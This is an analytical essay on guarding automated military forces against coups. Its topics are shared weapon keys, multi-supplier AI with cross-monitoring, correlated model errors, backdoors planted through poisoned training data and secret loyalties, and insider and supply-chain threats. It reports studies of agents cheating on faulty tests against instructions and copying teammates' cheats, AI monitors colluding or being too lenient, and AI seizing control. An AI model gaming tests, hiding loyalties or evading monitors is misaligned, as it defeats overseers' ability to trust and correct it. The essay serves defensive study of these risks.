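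If a country copied this system for autonomous weapons, it would protect the president against disloyal officers but make a self-coup easier. Requiring five officials to sign would not change this if the president could dismiss anyone who refused and appoint a replacement the same day. To protect the constitution, some of the officials would have to be ones the president cannot dismiss, such as the speaker of parliament, a senior judge and a member of the opposition.

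Sharing control in this way would be much harder to justify for a foreign war, when commanders may need to act within minutes. Germany's compromise is that parliament must normally approve sending armed forces abroad, but the government can act first in an emergency and seek approval afterwards. An emergency exception for weapons in the capital would be more dangerous, because a president planning a self-coup would probably declare an emergency. Any attack on protected places such as parliament or the courts should therefore always require several signatures.

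The president would also have to be unable to replace the locks. The National Security Agency is part of the executive branch, so an American president could order it to give every drone a new key that only the president's allies held. The weapons would need to reject new keys unless the officials who already hold keys, including those outside the president's control, had approved the change.

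## Can AI systems from different suppliers keep one another in check?

Locks limit who can give a weapon orders, but they offer little protection if the company that wrote the software has tampered with it. A government could reduce that danger by dividing the work among rivals, as rulers have long done with their armies. Several suppliers would build the automated force, and separate models would monitor it. This would probably make a coup through any one supplier harder. It would help much less against a flaw or tampering that affects all the suppliers, and today's AI models make many of the same mistakes.

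### Counterbalancing with software

Forethought recommends that armies buy autonomous systems from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could enable a coup by subverting its own products. But if the suppliers all use one company's AI to design and pilot their weapons, that company could subvert the whole force, so the AI models should come from different developers too. Developers with similar abilities could also monitor one another's systems in sensitive posts, which would limit the harm if one company's model had secret loyalties.

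The share of a force that is too large for one supplier to provide depends, as in any coup, on whether the rest of the force resists and where the weapons are. A supplier with a tenth of an army's drones could be very dangerous if those drones guarded the palace.

An early version of the idea appears in an appendix to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a report on how developers could argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The appendix is about AI systems that seize control for themselves, not human plotters, but it borrows the term "coup-proofing" from the study of governments. In its design, "watchdog" systems monitor "worker" systems and one another. Developers reward watchdogs for accusations they prove and penalise them for unjustified ones.

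The design is meant to raise the chance, *P*, that a system is caught. Clymer and colleagues expect a system to behave if

*U*(default) > *U*(unacceptable) · (1 − *P*) + *U*(caught) · *P*,

where each *U* is the value the system places on an outcome. Suppose it gets 0.9 for behaving, at most 1 for a successful violation and 0 if caught. It should then behave whenever *P* is above 10 per cent, so even mediocre watchdogs would be enough. But suppose a secretly loyal system valued a successful coup at 100. The watchdogs would then have to catch it more than 99 per cent of the time.

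Clymer and colleagues add that people must be able to check the AI watchdogs' accusations, and that the watchdogs must not collude with the AI systems they monitor. They suggest training the systems to have unrelated goals and arranging the work so that many systems would have to cooperate to do serious harm. They rate the approach as highly practical but only moderately convincing as evidence of safety.

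### When independent systems fail together

A common-mode failure is one flaw or act of tampering that defeats several supposedly independent systems at once. In an invented example, an army buys a third of its force from each of three suppliers. Each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of delivering software that plotters have subverted, and these chances are independent. If the plotters need at least two suppliers, their chance is

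3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7 per cent.

If there is also a 2 per cent chance that one act of tampering reaches every supplier, the plotters' chance rises to 2.7 per cent, and about three-quarters of that comes from this shared tampering. It might spread through shared training data, chips, code libraries or a base model that several companies adapt for their own products.

| Equal suppliers | Plotters need a majority, no shared cause | Plotters need a majority, 2% shared cause | One supplier is enough, 2% shared cause |
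|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 24.2% |

Going from three suppliers to five barely helps once there is a shared cause, because adding suppliers cannot reduce the risk below 2 per cent. The last column is more worrying, because if the other forces stand aside and let one subverted supplier win, each new supplier gives the plotters another way in. Counterbalancing with software therefore works only if the loyal systems would resist.

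Tampering through a shared component has nearly happened on a large scale. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. After about two years of helpful work, Jia Tan added a hidden back door that could have given them access to servers around the world. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux. Had it spread further, competing companies would all have installed it.

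### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared flaws by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. This method, called N-version programming, assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students at two American universities. Working separately, each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more.

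Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. If their failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have been expected to fail together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Comparing cosines is correct on paper but not with a computer's limited precision. In the first analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented them from making related mistakes.

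Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested only one small problem, and they thought several versions could still be more reliable than one, though by less than the theory predicted.

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, written for NASA, that testing cannot easily establish how independent two systems are when joint failures must be extremely rare. To be 95 per cent confident that two systems fail together less than once in a million cases, testers need about three million cases without a joint failure. To test how the systems would behave in a coup, they would also have to guess what the cases should look like.

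### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, when random choice would give 33 per cent. On another set the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An army that buys only the most accurate models may therefore get models that are more likely to make the same mistakes, even if it uses different suppliers.

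Different brand names can also hide how similar two models are. A Google model and one from Writer, a smaller American company, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A buyer who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

Shared errors make AI monitors too lenient. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) warns against treating agreement between companies' models as proof. One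 OpenAI model and several from Anthropic all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong, though a sample this small proves little by itself.

Buyers may be able to measure how similar AI systems are before choosing them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the answers of pairs of models together. If the combined text shrinks a lot, the two models write in similar patterns. They then measured how often the same models shared wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different 0.086. Comparing only the meaning of the answers did not predict shared failures. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than expected by chance, and nobody has tried the measure on software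 that controls weapons.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected from independent programs. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain.

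Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents ran on models from several companies and wrote 48 programs good enough to test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many programs had the same geometry error: they drew the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

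All these experiments measured honest mistakes, which are a poor guide to sabotage. If an executive secretly trains one company's model to be loyal to them, that does not change a rival's model, so suppliers may be more independent in this respect than they were in the experiments. The results are more relevant to hacking, since an attacker who finds a flaw in one supplier's code may find it in another's. They are also relevant to monitoring, because a disguised illegal order that fools the weapon's model is more likely to fool the monitor too.

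### Cheating that spreads between agents

Even different models could fail together if they learned bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents that ignored the instructions and cheated passed the test.

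Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94 per cent did when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating attempts, 34 per cent of the agents who then saw those attempts cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

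Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. When a warning appeared in the team's chat before the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 20 per cent of agents still cheated, compared with 82 per cent when it appeared afterwards. A monitor that raises the alarm only after a command system has approved an illegal order might also be less effective.

These agents copied a trick they could see. They did not secretly agree on a plan, hide anything from their teammates or serve a human plotter, so Vaid's results are not evidence that machines would join a coup. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of coding task. Fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and none tested a team of models from different suppliers, which is the case that matters most for counterbalancing.

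There is slight evidence that mixing suppliers might help. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model that Vaid tested became more likely to cheat. A monitor that does not copy other models' cheating could interrupt its spread. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so a buyer could not assume that one company's models are always less likely to copy cheating.

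Agents have also cheated when nobody planted a cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) describes agents that found fraudulent mathematical proofs in a shared library and reused them. Vaid notes that agents in such a swarm reported the cheating but lacked the tools to stop it. In another case, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any agent had tried to report the others. A watchdog therefore needs a separate channel to people who can act, and some power to halt the systems it watches.

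### What rival armies suggest about rival machines

Unlike the guards in De Bruin's cases, machines have no jobs to protect, so a second automated force would resist a coup only if its designers had programmed it to defend certain places against any attacker, including other government weapons. The force would also have to meet Quinlivan's conditions for a parallel army, including a separate chain of command. Drones from two suppliers would not meet that condition if they shared one command system.

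Rival forces can also fight each other, as Sudan's did in 2023. Automated forces might do so by mistake. If each of 20 bases had a monitor that wrongly reported a coup on one day in 10,000, there would be about seven false alarms in ten years. Human commanders usually telephone someone before acting on such a report, but a machine with permission to shoot might not wait. It would be safer to let each force block the other, by refusing to pass on its orders or locking its weapons, and to require human approval before either opens fire. Plotters could then try to delay that approval.

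Introducing the second force carries its own risk, because new security forces can provoke the old ones, as De Bruin found. A supplier about to lose business would more likely lobby or sue than attempt a coup. But if someone had already planted a secret loyalty in its systems, they would have a reason to use it before those systems were replaced.

Somebody must also command all the forces. In the three countries Quinlivan studied, that was the ruler, so rivalry between the forces protected only the ruler. A president who commands two automated fleets can order both to surround parliament, even if different companies supplied them. To guard against a self-coup, a government would have to divide authority over the fleets as well as the contracts to supply them.

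### What several suppliers would cost

Writing every program twice used to be so expensive that engineers did it only for a few critical jobs. The Airbus A310 airliner used two programs to control some of its wing surfaces, and disconnected the system if they disagreed for too long. Signals on part of Sweden's railways turned red if two programs gave different results. Nogueira and colleagues point out that AI has made writing the extra versions much cheaper. An army would still have to test, secure and update each one, and train people to use it.

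Knight and Leveson expected most projects to duplicate only their most dangerous functions. For an army, those might be the checks on whether an order is genuine and whether a target is protected. A government could use models from different companies for these checks even if one company built everything else.

Armies often cannot stop safely when two programs disagree, as railways can. If each system wrongly rejects 2 per cent of lawful orders, and the systems' mistakes are unrelated, requiring two systems to agree would block about 4 per cent of lawful orders. Adding a third system and requiring any two to agree would cut this to about 0.1 per cent. Wrongly blocking a few orders would do little harm around the capital but could lead to deaths at the front, so front-line commanders would press for fewer checks.

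Weapons from different suppliers must also work together, so they need common radio formats and maps, and a way to recognise one another as friendly. A flaw in anything they share could make every fleet fail at once, and the office that runs a shared system gains power over every fleet. Engineers can limit this by sharing only short messages in a fixed format, with each supplier writing its own code to read them. That is slower and more expensive than giving everyone the same software, so an army in a hurry would probably choose the shared software.

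The June 2026 memorandum already favours several suppliers, and the White House blamed the previous administration's rules for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". But a spare model held in case a company withdraws does not monitor the one in use. Phasing out Anthropic's models also leaves the military with one fewer supplier whose models could independently check the others.

The number of suppliers able to do this work could fall. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of frontier AI developers, and thinks a government might merge the leading projects for national security. If AI does most AI research, the leading company could also pull far ahead of the others. Its rivals might then know too little about how loyalties are hidden to find one in its models. Forethought accepts that merging the projects could reduce dangerous racing and make theft by foreign states harder,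 but prefers to avoid a merger unless those gains are necessary.

Even with one dominant developer, an army could use an older or weaker model from another company as its monitor. OpenAI's tests suggest this could work if the monitor could read the stronger model's reasoning and that reasoning was honest. Such a monitor would miss more than a stronger one, but the dominant developer would have played no part in training it.

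## How can the engineers who maintain automated forces be checked?

An army that divides its software among rival suppliers still relies on the people who train the models, sign the updates and hold the keys. The best way to check them is to require at least two people to make any software change and to keep a record of changes that nobody can secretly erase. Background checks help less, because they mostly find unreliable people rather than disloyal ones. Neither method works well against the executives who run the checks.

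### Why suspicion moves to the people who write the software

Rulers vet officers because officers command troops. In an automated force, they also need to check the engineers who can update every drone at once. An engineer's tampering might look like routine work because it could involve changing only a few lines of code among thousands.

AI companies already have to worry about their own staff. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) describes an engineer charged in October with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used and that had no security camera. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights or source code. The charge is for eavesdropping rather than tampering, and the case has not yet been tried. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*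 (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers say AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

Executives are harder to check than engineers. Junior staff have direct access to training data and weights, and their work attracts less attention, but they usually need a colleague's approval to release anything. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. The people who would have to refuse an executive's request also depend on that executive for their jobs.

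Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen as a precedent. Its engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. The company sold about 11 million cars with this software, and regulators passed them for years. University researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Many people inside the company knew, but its own controls did not stop the cheating.

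Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest source of secret loyalties and wants security that holds even against senior executives. Such security requires approval from at least one person the executive cannot dismiss. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies limit who can use their most advanced internal models, possibly through security clearances, and set up a board to oversee that use. A board appointed by the chief executive would be a weak check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside auditors with access to companies' non-public information, who would be harder to pressure.

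### How a few people can reach many machines

In 2019 hackers broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software many organisations use to manage their networks. The US government later identified them as Russian intelligence. They tampered with the system that turns source code, the text programmers write, into a finished program. The source code showed no sign of tampering, and SolarWinds signed the altered updates, so customers' computers accepted them as genuine. From spring 2020, up to 18,000 customers installed an altered update. The hackers then broke into about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies, and nobody discovered the operation until a security firm investigated a theft from its own network in December 2020.

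The XZ Utils back door came from a trusted contributor, whereas the SolarWinds hackers were outsiders. One volunteer had maintained the tool largely alone, and accounts that may have been fake pressed him to share control. Reviewers who read only the public source code would not have seen the code that activated the back door, because it was in the downloaded package but not in the source.

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture why inspecting source code may not be enough to find a back door. A compiler is a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Thompson described a compiler that would add a back door whenever it translated the login program, and would also add this trick to every new copy of itself, so the source code of both programs could be clean. The computer scientist David Wheeler later developed a test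 that rebuilds the suspect compiler with the help of an unrelated one and compares the results. A plotter would have to corrupt both compilers to pass the test.

An AI model that helps train its successor could pass on a loyalty in a similar way. Wheeler's test would not work there, because two training runs rarely produce identical models.

A plotter might also tamper with a model through its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how much tampered data this takes. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to make each one write gibberish when it saw a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. This failed with 100 tampered documents but worked at every model size with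 250. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

Spot checks would therefore be a poor defence. If the largest model were trained on 260 million documents, an auditor who read 100,000 of them at random would have about a 9 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250.

The experiment does not show that 250 documents could make an army's model disloyal. Writing gibberish is much simpler than secretly serving a politician, and today's leading models have far more than the 13 billion parameters of the largest model tested. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour would survive the safety training that companies add later. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

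### How well has vetting worked?

A US security clearance depends on a check of a person's criminal record, finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Vetting can miss determined insiders. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

The people who handle American nuclear weapons must also pass the Personnel Reliability Program, which adds a medical evaluation and continued monitoring by supervisors. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) collects the program's records. In 1975 the program removed 5,128 of 119,625 people (4.3 per cent), and in 1990 it removed 1,900 of 66,510 (2.9 per cent). From 1975 to 1990, drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of removals and alcohol for 11 per cent. Other grounds included negligence, poor attitude and contempt for the law, but none was disloyalty as such.

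The program also missed dangerous people. In January 1990 a missile technician on a submarine based at Bangor, Washington, killed two crewmates and a shop clerk, then himself. The navy later learned that people knew he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. A plotter who behaved well at work would be harder to notice.

Armies relax such checks when they are busy or short of people. Abrams notes that the rules described the program as a peacetime program that might be impractical in war. According to ClearanceJobs (2025), staff can start restricted duties on an interim certificate while a new background investigation is under way. Engineers for an automated force would be scarcest during a war, when an army would be most tempted to hire them before vetting them.

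The National Security Agency tried to limit insiders by requiring them to work in pairs. Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered its computer systems, took about 1.5 million secret documents, according to a 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General. In June 2013, after his first disclosures, the agency began 40 security measures, including a rule that two people must be present in its data centres and machine rooms. Two years later, it told Congress that 34 were complete. The inspector general examined seven of the measures and found that the agency had fully or partly carried out only four. The two-person rule was only partly in place, and inspectors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The agency had also not reduced the number of people with special access. In 2019, Defense One reported that another inspector general's review had again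 found data centres without proper two-person controls.

If the NSA, with its budget and expertise, could not finish this in six years, an army should not assume that a written rule is working.

### Following one update through the checks

Technical controls do not depend on knowing who is loyal. Suppose an engineer wants to change the software that selects a drone's targets.

Under separation of duties, an engineer can write a change but cannot approve or release it. Two colleagues must review it first. Suppose three of 50 engineers are plotting and one of them writes the change. If engineers choose their own reviewers, the plotter can ask the other two to approve it. If a computer picks the reviewers at random, the chance of getting both plotters is 2/49 × 1/48, or about one in 1,200. Honest reviewers can still miss a well-disguised fault. If each misses it half the time, independently,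 both will miss it a quarter of the time.

Next, several organisations separately turn the approved source code into a finished program. If the build is reproducible, they all get identical files, so any difference reveals a mistake or tampering. An outside organisation with SolarWinds' source code could probably have caught the tampering this way. Officials then sign the file, and the drones reject anything without a valid signature. A signature proves who released a program but doesn't prove that it is safe, and the tampered SolarWinds updates had valid signatures.

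An AI model's weights need a different check. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. The supplier, the army and an outside auditor can each store the hash of the version the auditor tested, and the command system can recompute the hash and compare it with the stored copies before running the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regular checks of this kind on models in use, preferably enforced by hardware.

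Checking a model while it is still training is much harder, because its weights keep changing. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving a copy at every step, but admit that this would take too much storage. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so saving 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes for the weights alone. Saving every thousandth step would take only 200 terabytes, but would leave gaps in the record.

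A tamper-evident log records who wrote, approved and released each version of the software. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so if someone alters an old entry, the hashes no longer match. Plotters could rewrite the whole log, but comparing its latest hash with copies stored elsewhere would reveal the change.

| Control | Insider it stops | Insider it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
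| Separation of duties | One engineer acting alone | Plotters who hold all the necessary roles, or a manager who can reassign them |
| Review by several people | Someone whose tampering is obvious | Someone whose tampering looks like an honest mistake |
| Reproducible builds | Someone who tampers with one build system | Someone who gets bad code past the reviewers |
| Signatures | Someone without the signing key | The key holders |
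| Hashes kept in several places | Someone who swaps the model after testing | Someone who tampered with its training |
| Tamper-evident logs | Someone who needs to hide the change for years | Someone who expects to hold power before anyone reads the log |

A log of updates deters coup plotters less than thieves, because plotters may not care about being discovered afterwards. A mandatory delay of a day or two before any update reaches units near the capital would give someone outside the army time to read the log.

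### What changes when AI writes the code?

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September 2026. An army whose suppliers work this way needs fewer engineers and so has fewer people to vet, but each engineer can change far more software. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that a company's internal models could greatly increase the damage a malicious employee can do, including by corrupting the training of later models.

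The Pentagon's rules on AI-assisted programming took effect on 8 September 2026. *Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026) requires the armed services to protect their automated build systems as critical infrastructure. Its section on AI, quoted in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. A human must approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used.

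The human approval rule protects better against a model's mistakes than against a disloyal engineer, who could be the one giving approval. Requiring a second person to approve would fix that. Reviewers may also struggle to keep up. If AI produces ten times as much code and the number of reviewers stays the same, each line gets a tenth of the attention.

The record of models would be most useful after someone discovers a compromised one. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model, subverted by Chinese intelligence, that spends nine months adding subtle flaws to American software. Companies then have to rewrite years of work because they cannot tell which code is safe. With good records, an army could at least identify the programs the model had worked on. These records will be difficult to keep. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* notes that AI-generated code makes it harder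 to track where software came from.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) suggests that AI agents submit evidence that each important change meets the security rules. A separate program could check that evidence, which would save reviewers time. Forethought wants AI systems that do research to refuse requests to get around security or insert secret loyalties. That would restore some of the protection that reluctant employees used to provide, as long as an executive could not remove the refusal.

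### Delay, discrimination and loyalty tests

Every check slows updates, and soldiers can die while they wait for a fix to a new kind of jamming. But quick releases are also risky. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update. An army could allow a faster procedure for urgent fixes at the front, as long as those updates expired within days, reached only a few units at first and could not change the rules on targets or keys.

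Vetting can also punish people for where they come from. Abrams reports that Russians held most of the sensitive nuclear posts in the Soviet Union, although they were barely half the population. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. The engineer in the OpenAI case is a Saudi national, and companies might respond by avoiding whole nationalities. Companies that did so would lose skilled people and still miss disloyal citizens like Ames.

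Vetting would do the most harm if it selected engineers for loyalty to a leader. From August 1934 German soldiers swore obedience to Adolf Hitler by name, whereas American officials swear to support the Constitution. In May 2025 the US government's personnel agency told departments to ask job applicants how they would advance the president's executive orders, though it later said applicants could leave the question blank. If a government used such a question to choose the people who hold an army's keys, it would favour those least likely to refuse an illegal change. Lawmakers could limit this by publishing the grounds for rejection, letting applicants appeal to an independent panel and forbidding questions about party or policy.

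### Who can report an executive?

When an executive orders the tampering, a junior engineer may be the only witness. In the earlier model of secrecy, a five-person plot stays hidden 90 per cent of the time if each member has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. If legal protection for whistleblowers raised that chance to 10 per cent, the plot would stay hidden only 59 per cent of the time.

American law protects employees of defence contractors who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about lawbreaking on a contract. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it defines these risks mainly by deaths, injuries and financial damage, so a report of a hidden loyalty might not be covered. Companies can also discourage people from speaking. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it,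 and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after it became public.

Controls against leaks can also silence whistleblowers. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, a programme Snowden had exposed, was unlawful. The measures the NSA adopted to stop another Snowden would also have made that programme harder to expose. Engineers therefore need a way to report secret matters, without publishing them, to someone who is cleared to read the code and does not answer to the executive or the head of state. German soldiers can already complain directly to parliament's commissioner for the armed forces, and a parliament could give suppliers' engineers the same right.
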